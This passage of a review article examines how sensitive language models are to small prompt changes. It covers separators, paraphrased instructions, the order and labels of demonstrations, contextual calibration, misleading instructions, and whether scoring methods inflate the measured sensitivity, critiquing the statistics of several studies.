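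They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The three main benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). For these models, they scored answers by probability. They put the demonstrations and the question in a single user message, a simple set-up not designed to get the best scores.

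Gemma's spread was 29.4 points on MMLU, 16.4 on CommonsenseQA and 10.5 on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the other three models' results before and after Su and colleagues added a prompt line naming the separator. The spreads with that line are calculated from their published scores for each character.

| Benchmark and model | Mean score (%) | Mean, separator named (%) | Spread (points) | Spread, separator named (points) |
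|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
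| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Adding a line that names the separator raised the mean score in all nine rows, in some cases by a lot, and Su and colleagues conclude that it makes models more robust. But the spread grew in four of the rows, and for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA it grew by 17 points because some characters benefited much more than others. The added line therefore does not reliably protect against a bad choice of separator.

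Some of the large spreads depend on one or two characters. Gemma scored 65% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark and between 79% and 81% with each of the other 29 characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Su and colleagues tested only on MMLU, had the largest MMLU spread, 45.6 points. It scored 33% with a question mark, 49% with a colon and 61% with an exclamation mark, while the other 27 results lay between 65% and 79%. The researchers had to extract GPT-4o's answers from generated text, and they replaced their first extraction rule because it failed to parse the outputs correctly. Some of the 45.6 points may also reflect unusual answer formats.

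Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on MMLU, at 52%, with an ordinary newline as the separator, and around 40% with most other characters. But Qwen scored higher with an exclamation mark (65%) than with a newline (52%).

Su and colleagues also claim that changing the separator can put any model in first place, but their detailed MMLU scores for the three smaller models support this only if each model can use a different separator. When all three used the same separator character, Qwen led with 25 of the characters, Gemma led with five, and Llama 3.1 8B never led.

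They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on conversations with randomly varied separators, and concluded that this didn't help. The ordinary fine-tuned version they used for comparison was already steady, with an MMLU spread of only 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 after the varied training. Without results for the model before fine-tuning, it is hard to tell why the ordinary version was so much steadier than the other models.

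### Rephrased instructions

Checking that an instruction has kept its meaning takes more work when its wording changes than when only its formatting does. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write new versions of the instructions for 25 tasks, about 200 per task on average, and then checked every version by hand. They judged 90% valid for LMentry, which contains simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, which contains more difficult reasoning tasks. They discarded the rest and added 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases, for a total of 39 tasks and about 6.5 million model answers.

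The main experiment used 16 open instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, including Flan-T5, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon. A smaller test used four OpenAI models. Mizrahi and colleagues scored LMentry with its official script and the other tasks by exact string matching, which they admit is strict.

Kendall's $W$ measures how closely the rankings of the models agree across different wordings of an instruction. It is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another.

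When Mizrahi and colleagues put the discarded paraphrases back and ranked the models by their average or best score across all instructions, the ranking hardly changed, so invalid paraphrases do not explain the variation in rankings. The models' familiarity with particular wordings cannot fully explain it either, because rankings also varied under paraphrases that people wrote after the models were trained.

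Changing a single word could have large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in LMentry instructions lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Changing the full stop at the end of an instruction to a colon raised the accuracy of Nous-Hermes, another open model, from 4% to 65% on one task. The same edit lowered Alpaca-13B's accuracy from 61% to 19% on another task. OpenAI's models were also sensitive to small edits. Putting quotation marks around the two words to compare raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 4% to 70% on a question about which was longer.

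The differences between individual pairs call for some caution, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked pairs with large differences and tested each instruction on only 100 questions. If 200 instructions all had a true success rate of 50% and each was tested on its own random 100 questions, luck alone would put the best about 27 points ahead of the worst. The figures for "excludes" and "lacks" are more reliable because they average over several pairs of instructions.

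A model's best score was often far above its average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B each reached 74% with their best instruction but averaged 17% and 15% across all the instructions. A developer who writes one fixed instruction can search for the best one and mostly ignore the others, provided it also works well on new questions. People who type their own requests will get results closer to the average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend different scores for the two situations.

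Larger models of that period were still sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites results for Llama-2-chat in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter version to 15.6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

### Average quality and stability

These studies show that wording matters, but not which wordings are stable. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues (not the Xie and Liang of the 2021 paper on Bayesian inference) looked for an answer in 132,000 prompts. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus answered the originals and the variants, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored each answer from 1 to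 100, giving the most weight to accuracy and relevance.

Not all of the variants preserve the instruction's meaning. There were two of each kind: paraphrases, versions with irrelevant background, changes of style, versions with typos, and deliberately vague versions. To produce the vague ones, Xie and colleagues told Gemini to use words like "roughly" and make the request seem less strict. But Grok compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that followed the vaguer wording could lose points for being less exact.

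For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 11 scores. Across the 12,000 instructions the best-fitting line was

$$\mu = 93.6 - 1.083\,\sigma, \qquad R^2 = 0.70 .$$

An instruction whose scores had a standard deviation of 5 points would have an expected mean score of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 points would have an expected mean of about 72. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law and infer that something in the prompt's language causes both good performance and stability.

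The data don't establish that inference, because each point on the line is a different task with its own 11 wordings. The line shows that scores vary less on tasks where Qwen does well, but it doesn't show that a better wording of the same task would be more stable. Part of the relation also follows from how the mean and standard deviation are calculated. If all 11 answers score 90 and then one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. Scores also can't exceed 100, so they can't vary much when the mean is close to 100.

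Qwen apparently answered each version only once, so the standard deviation may also include run-to-run variation. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares large sets of outputs because of such variation.

To find the words associated with stability, Xie and colleagues selected the 3,247 instructions with an above-median mean and a below-median standard deviation. They then looked for words and short phrases that were unusually common in this group compared with the other 8,753 instructions. Two kinds stood out: specialist vocabulary, such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "specification", and explicit directions about what to do, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation".

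The group contains 27% of the instructions, which is puzzlingly close to the 25% that a split at the medians would put there if quality and stability were unrelated. An $R^2$ of 0.70 would normally imply a much larger share, so the relation may come mostly from a minority of instructions with very poor and erratic answers. A simpler explanation for the word patterns is that "algorithm" is common in programming requests, which Qwen may answer more consistently however people phrase them.

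In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing cause and effect, Xie and colleagues built a tool that rewrites prompts to include both patterns and tried it on 2,000 samples in each of six domains. The standard deviation of Grok's scores fell by 23% to 53% in the six domains. In coding, it fell from 13.0 to 7.7 points, and the mean rose from 77 to 83. But the mean fell from 79 to 73 in creative writing and from 83 to 81 on health questions.

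However, the tool does more than rephrase. In their example, it changes a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses quicksort. The original prompt leaves the method open, so some of the variation in the answers was legitimate, and the rewritten prompt removes that variation by asking for something narrower. This may be good advice for a user who knows which method they want, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model will treat two equivalent requests alike.

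## Changes to the examples in the prompt

Unlike a bare instruction, a few-shot prompt requires choosing which demonstrations to include, how to label them and what order to put them in. The effect of order is the easiest to study in isolation, because reordering the demonstrations keeps every word in the prompt.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 possible orders of four labelled examples, two positive and two negative, from SST-2, a set of film-review snippets. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a similar range with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 54.3% to 93.4%. Swapping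 the order of the only two examples in one of their prompts lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Larger models did better only on some tasks. On SST-2, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, where the model sorts subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding demonstrations raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

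An order of examples that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so a developer can't count on reusing it. Lu and colleagues found that an order which scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. They also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model, and the rank correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models was 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model scored almost the same under every order on SST-2, so its ranking reflects tiny differences. With 24 orders, chance also commonly produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction. But good sequences of labels didn't transfer between models either, so a simple rule such as "alternate positive and negative" would not have worked.

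The bad orders did share a symptom: under most of them, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without any labelled test data. The model first writes new, unlabelled texts in the style of the demonstrations. It then classifies those texts under each candidate order, and the method calculates the entropy of the resulting labels,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v ,$$

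where $p_v$ is the share of texts that received label $v$. If an order leads the model to call 95 of 100 texts positive, $H$ is 0.20. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels, so the method would choose that order. For the 0.8-billion GPT-2 on SST-2, choosing orders this way raised mean accuracy from 74.5% to 84.8%, compared with 88.9% for the orders that really were best. The average gain over 11 tasks was 13% in relative terms. The method assumes that the labels should come out roughly even, which would be a poor assumption for, say, a fraud detector.

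### Three biases towards particular answers

Zhao and colleagues attribute the one-sided predictions to three biases. The first is towards the label that appears most often in the demonstrations. When the prompt had only one demonstration, GPT-3 often repeated that demonstration's label. On DBPedia, where the model assigns a text to one of 14 topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one. GPT-3 also repeated answers from the prompt when it had to supply a fact, such as a person's birthplace. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers were repeats, although repeating an answer was correct only 24.7% of the time.

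The second bias, towards the most recent label, explains why order matters even if the labels are balanced. After two positive reviews and then two negative ones, GPT-3 mostly predicted "negative". Recency could also outweigh the majority label, since nearly 90% of predictions were negative when three positive reviews preceded a single negative one. On the factual questions, the model overused answers from the demonstrations, by about 8 percentage points for each of the first two, 14 for the third and 16 for the fourth.

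The third bias is toward words that are common in the training text, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrations. GPT-3 tended to predict such words, so it chose "book" as a DBPedia topic 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Across the 14 topics, the correlation between how common a label's name is and how often the model predicted it was 0.67. Replacing a label with a rarer synonym can therefore change the answers, even when every demonstration uses the new name.

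### Contextual calibration

Together, these biases often raise the probability of one answer for every input. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so calling a review positive whenever that probability exceeded 50% produced many errors. A cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly, because the probabilities were generally higher for positive reviews than for negative ones.

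Contextual calibration estimates where the line should be without using labelled data. The user keeps the instruction and demonstrations, and replaces the real question with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A". A model without bias would give both answers a probability of 50%. Whatever it gives instead is an estimate of the bias that this particular prompt produces. The user then divides the probabilities for each real input by the probabilities for the empty one. Suppose there are two possible answers:

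| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the content-free input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability for a real input | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Real divided by content-free | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Calibration changes the model's choice from the first answer to the second, because the real input made the second answer more probable than the prompt alone did. With two answers, the division has the same effect as moving the cut-off for an answer from 50% to its content-free probability, so the first answer here needs a probability above 70%.

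Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. On AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's mean accuracy with four demonstrations from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also cut the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On DBPedia, it raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy with one demonstration from 25.9% to 61.6%, so adding a demonstration no longer lowered accuracy. Calibration brought little or no gain where the model already did well. On the factual questions, the largest model's score with four demonstrations went from 62.0% to 61.8%.

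The choice of content-free input also matters. In a test on SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." This remedy for prompt sensitivity therefore requires choosing another piece of text carefully, although every option that Zhao and colleagues listed gave higher accuracy than no calibration.

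Calibration applies the same correction to every question, so it can move the dividing line between positive and negative but can't change which of two reviews the model rates as more positive. This may be why it did not remove the effect of the demonstrations' order. When Lu and colleagues calibrated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on prompts with two demonstrations, accuracy rose substantially, but the variation between prompts remained high.

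### Wrong labels that barely matter

Models can also respond too little to the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones. In the kitchen prompt, a random label could place the milk in the cupboard. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by at most 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

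Other properties of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Without the pairing of inputs with labels, models often did no better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly provide the model with the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format. On this view, the model had already learned in training how to match inputs to answers.

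The averages have exceptions, which show that models do not always ignore labels. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. Random labelling is also a mild form of mislabelling, because in a task with two labels about half the random labels are correct. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it stayed above the score without demonstrations. They also cite later work in which negated labels substantially lowered classification scores. Weber and colleagues, reviewing the same debate, add that how much correct labels matter depends on the model's size and how wordy the instruction is, and that some models can learn even nonsensical pairings from a prompt.

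Wrong labels change the prompt's meaning, so a score that stays steady when they are introduced does not show useful robustness. If a user teaches an unusual rule, for instance that rice belongs in the fridge because the cupboard has weevils, a model that relies on its training instead of the examples will consistently give the wrong answer.

### Misleading instructions and a human comparison

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models depend on what an instruction says. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared proper instructions, which described this task, with misleading ones, which described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news, and irrelevant ones, which included a remark about boiling bonito flakes. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 did about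 equally well with all three kinds. Its accuracy fell below 50% only when the instruction was removed, leaving just the two sentences.

Webson and Pavlick used in-context learning with demonstrations only for GPT-3. They trained the other models on the examples, which changed the models' weights. The GPT-3 result can also be read charitably, because sixteen worked examples already show what the task is, and a person who had studied them might also ignore a strange sentence about fish flakes.

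Ignoring the instruction is harder to justify when the prompt has no demonstrations. In one such test, T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% on the original task when the prompt asked whether the first sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so T0++ would have scored only 52.7% if it had followed the grammar instruction. Across all the instructions, though, it scored significantly higher with proper ones than with misleading or irrelevant ones.

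The argument assumes that people would do badly with bad instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with 597 responses from online workers, who saw no demonstrations. The researchers chose sentences for which following a misleading instruction would always produce the opposite answer to the original task. When given an irrelevant remark, people mostly ignored it and, like the models, judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With one remark about English grammar, people scored 79% on that task and GPT-4 scored 75%. Ignoring irrelevant text is therefore not a sign of a defect in the models.

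However, people usually followed misleading instructions, while T0++ and Flan-T5 often continued with the original task. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people scored 0% on the original task because they answered the question they were given. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, apparently because they did the original task instead. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, but its results varied widely between instructions, and each model's score for an instruction was based on only five pairs of sentences.

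The same model can respond too little to one part of a prompt and too much to another. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments with trained models, changing the answer words from "yes" and "no" to near-equivalents such as "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning considerably. The choice of answer words mattered more than whether the instruction described the right task.

### Choices that depend on one another

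The experiments on order, labels and calibration mostly changed one thing at a time. Weber and colleagues varied ten choices together in 1,536 combinations, using LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned Alpaca counterparts. They tested each combination on the same 600 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy for the large models ranged from below chance to 67%.

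The instruction attached to the question had the largest average effect, partly because Weber and colleagues tested 15 instructions in advance and compared the best two with the worst two. Instruction tuning consistently helped. Using five demonstrations instead of two, or balancing their labels, had small positive effects that were not statistically significant. The large models did worse when all the demonstrations had the same label or when they came from a different task. Varying the instructions attached to the demonstrations made little difference.

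Weber and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every question, so the effects of lucky and unlucky orders would largely cancel out over 600 questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of using one fixed order throughout, and the apparent unimportance of the examples' arrangement need not contradict Lu and colleagues.

Calibration lowered average accuracy for every model size except the smallest. It was also the choice whose effect depended most on the others, with eight significant interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one choice changes with another. If calibration adds 10 points under one instruction and removes 10 under a second, its average effect is zero even though it changes accuracy under both. The 7-billion-parameter models got their best results with calibration on, combined with particular instructions and demonstrations from a different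 task.

A developer therefore can't assume that choosing the instruction, the demonstrations and whether to calibrate one at a time will give the best combination. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 prompts. The number of demonstrations and the balance of their labels had few or no interactions, so those are safer to choose separately.

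### Renamed variables in a numerical task

Demonstrations can consist almost entirely of numbers, as when a user pastes in rows from a table and asks the model to predict a missing value. Robot trajectories written into a prompt are another case. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, created such a task from scratch, so that no model could have seen the data in training. Each row had ten input values, and the target was a fixed weighted sum of them plus a little noise:

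$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \varepsilon .$$

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10, 20 or 500 complete rows as demonstrations, and measured its average absolute error on 1,000 new rows. Then they renamed the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, shuffled the columns, or reversed the order of the rows, none of which affects the sum. The table shows the percentage change in average error, regardless of direction. The inputs came from either a normal distribution or an exponential one, which produces only positive values, a few of them large.

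| Change | Inputs | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New variable names | Normal | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| New variable names | Exponential | 82.1% | 39.7% | 5.8% |
| Columns shuffled | Normal | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| Columns shuffled | Exponential | 1.4% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Rows reversed | Normal | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% |
| Rows reversed | Exponential | 69.2% | 32.0% | 2.0% |

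The 82% figure comes from the case with ten demonstrations and exponential inputs, where the original error was 0.87. Liu and colleagues' measure doesn't show whether the error rose or fell. A fall of 82% would put it at 0.16, which is implausibly low for ten noisy rows with ten unknown weights. A rise of 82% would put it at 1.59, the same as always guessing the average of the training data. The error probably rose, in which case the new names eliminated all the benefit of the demonstrations.

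It is also the largest figure in the study of GPT-4o-mini, and it comes from a single simulated dataset. The same renaming changed the error of Llama-3-8B by only 2.8% with 10 demonstrations and 0.8% with 20. Reversing the rows changed Llama's error by 9.7% and 3.7%, respectively. The extreme result therefore comes from one model in one setting, though both models were affected.

As with accuracy, a steady average error can hide changes in individual predictions. With 20 rows and normal inputs, shuffling the columns changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by less than 0.1%. Liu and colleagues submitted every prompt twice and compared the predictions row by row. In all the in-context settings, including that one, the irrelevant edit changed the predictions significantly more than resubmitting the same prompt did.

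With ten rows and exponential inputs, telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order reduced the effect of reversing them from 69% to 44%. With 500 rows, the effect grew from 2% to nearly 6%.

### A model built for tables

General language models have to read a table as text, so its rows must come in some order. TabPFN, a neural network trained specifically to predict values in tables, also learns from examples supplied with the question, but it is designed to ignore the order of rows and columns. It doesn't receive variable names, so the 82% result has no equivalent for TabPFN.

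With exponential inputs, reversing the rows changed TabPFN's error by 0.8% for ten examples and 0.5% for 500. Shuffling the columns changed it by 2.8% and 1.3%. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini isn't perfectly even, because TabPFN's figures are averages over 100 simulated datasets. TabPFN was also far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini with 500 examples, with an average error of 0.10 against 0.78, though it was slightly less accurate with ten.

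Liu and colleagues still count this as a failure, and compare it to a calculator whose total depends on the order in which the numbers are entered. They have a point in principle, since shuffling the columns changed the error of a random forest, a standard statistical method, by only 0.01%. But a 1% change in an already small error would rarely affect a decision based on the predictions. TabPFN's results suggest that designing a network to account for an irrelevant feature, such as column order, removes most of its sensitivity to that feature, whereas instructions in the prompt did not.

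### Attention to the first and last examples

Liu and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the attention scores of Llama-3-8B. These are weights that control how much information the model draws from each earlier token when it computes a token. The researchers added up the weights that the tokens of the predicted value gave to each demonstration. The first and last demonstrations received more weight than those in the middle. Within each row, the variables at the start and end also received more. When the researchers shuffled the columns, the extra weight stayed at the same positions, which rules out the explanation that some variables mattered more.

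This partly matches what Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the last demonstration influenced the answer most but the first had no such advantage. The analysis is only descriptive, since nobody tested whether evening out the attention weights made the predictions steadier. It was also done on Llama, whose errors changed much less than GPT-4o-mini's. Liu and colleagues therefore call uneven attention a plausible explanation.

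### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Early models could fit only a limited number of examples in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues still saw high variation with 16 examples. Lu and colleagues tested up to 64 and concluded that sensitivity to the order of examples was probably a fundamental problem of in-context learning, however many examples the prompt contained.

For GPT-4o-mini, reversing the rows had less effect each time the number of rows increased, up to 500. The effect fell from 34% to 10% with normal inputs and from 69% to 2% with exponential ones. Liu and colleagues say that more examples did not make the model more robust. This is true of their results as a whole, although their figures for row order suggest the opposite. Shuffling the columns had its largest effect at 500 rows, and so did renaming the variables when the inputs were normal.

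The decline may have occurred because each row has less influence when there are hundreds of them, so its position matters less. Or GPT-4o-mini may have made little use of the additional rows, in which case rearranging them would have little effect. With exponential inputs, its error was 0.77 with 20 rows and 0.78 with 500, while ordinary linear regression on 4,000 rows reached 0.08. The test covered only one alternative order, the exact reverse, on a single dataset for each type of input.

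*Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of choosing different demonstrations from the effect of reordering the same ones. It concludes that order still has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to find, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues reported for GPT-2 and GPT-3 four years earlier. However, its numerical results come from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2024, so they can't establish how strongly the leading models of 2026 depend on the order of their examples.

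## How much sensitivity remains in current models

Many of the results so far come from experiments that used older models and scored their answers with a script. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity, in both older and newer models, comes from this scoring rather than from the models themselves.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

Hua and colleagues tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The others required free answers: NarrativeQA to questions about stories, MATH to mathematics problems, and SimpleQA to short factual questions. They used GPT-4o to help write 12 templates for each benchmark by paraphrasing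 the original prompts. Some of the multiple-choice templates lettered the options and others numbered them. One specified the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another just ended with "Response:".

Scripts for scoring multiple-choice questions usually compare the probabilities of the permitted answers and ignore what the model would write. Suppose a model is about to reply "I have chosen option B", as the template asks. Almost all of its next-token probability is on "I", so the script compares the tiny probabilities left for "A", "B", "C" and "D". The largest of these may not belong to the option the model is about to name, in which case a model that follows the template and chooses correctly can still be marked wrong.

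The NarrativeQA script scores free-form answers by counting the words they share with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues therefore scored the same benchmarks again with a language model as judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

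Rankings of the models became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the first two columns can be compared fairly, because likelihood scoring was possible only for the open models. Adding three commercial models makes a ranking look steadier if they score well above the rest, as they did on ARC-Challenge, because changing the template rarely closes a wide gap. On GPQA, the four open models still changed places often. With four models, a correlation of 0.50 indicates more disorder than two separate swaps between neighbours, which would give 0.60. The open models may have scored similarly on such a hard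 test, so small changes in accuracy could reorder them.

The MATH results are evidence against the idea that a lenient judge simply hides the differences. A script that extracts the final answer and checks whether it is algebraically equivalent to the reference produced almost the same rank correlation as the judge (0.96 in both cases). Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also changed very little, except in the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their standard deviation was 2.0 points when Gemini judged them and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did, so a judge can add some variation of its own.

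The objection is strongest for chat models that receive a question without demonstrations, as in these multiple-choice templates. It applies less to the work of Sclar and colleagues, who always included at least one demonstration, which showed the model that the label should come directly after the separator. A model that has picked up this pattern puts its probability on the labels, so likelihood scoring is a fairer test of it. The objection applies more to the work of Mizrahi and colleagues, who scored many of their tasks by exact string matching.

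### The same average from different answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers without telling them what the study was about. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, except on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more among themselves.

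The hand-marked answers also give a flip rate, which can't be calculated from the averages. The table shows how often a question had the same mark under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
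| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues call these rates high and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But 73% agreement means that about 80 of the 300 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, this happened with 24 of the 50 questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, seven of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong, but Gemma 2's average accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues put gibberish in front of GPT-4.1's questions.

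These flip rates describe a user who tries a dozen wordings. The effect of a single switch is smaller, and it can be estimated from Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of marks. If $p$ is the overall share of correct answers, two templates chosen at random give different marks on a fraction

$$2p(1-p)(1-\kappa)$$

of the questions. The first part, $2p(1-p)$, can't exceed one half. On GPQA, where kappa was 0.67, one change of template therefore altered the mark on at most about 16% of questions. Over all six benchmarks kappa was 0.81, which gives at most 9%.

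Some of these flips may have causes other than the wording. Hua and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same prompt, and although they used greedy decoding, commercial models can still vary at temperature 0. The MATH templates also used different worked examples. With only 50 questions per benchmark, the 52% for GPQA could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. Still, the study's data support a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Much of the variation in average scores came from bad marking, but a fair number of individual answers did change, especially on hard questions.

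### Reworded clinical questions

Individual answers matter in medicine because a patient gets one diagnosis, not an average. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested several models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Some edits to the questions replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and others changed the sentence structure. Alkaeed reports that the models mostly handled simple substitutions but often failed when sentences were rearranged or misleading context was added, and that models trained on medical text were not reliably safer than general ones.

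In a worked example, one edit to the prompt caused a formatting error and another changed the answer. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asks for a diagnosis in a specified data format. With the original wording, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After the synonym edit, it made the same diagnosis but used the wrong field names, so a strict scoring script could have marked it wrong. After the structural edit, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, which is incorrect regardless of format.

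The study provides little evidence about current models, despite its recent date. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, and the last two belong to an older type of network that wasn't built to follow instructions in a prompt. Its edits also need checking, because software chose the replacement terms partly by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. One example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A model that answers differently after such an edit may do so because the sentence no longer makes sense.

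### Agents given reworded tasks

Marking is less of a problem when a test is scored on what the model did. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, in which an agent works for an airline's customer service and talks to a simulated customer. The agent passes only if the booking database ends up in the correct state, regardless of how it phrased its messages. They excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Their second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. A script compares each final answer with a reference answer and allows for only some differences in format, so marking could still be a problem there.

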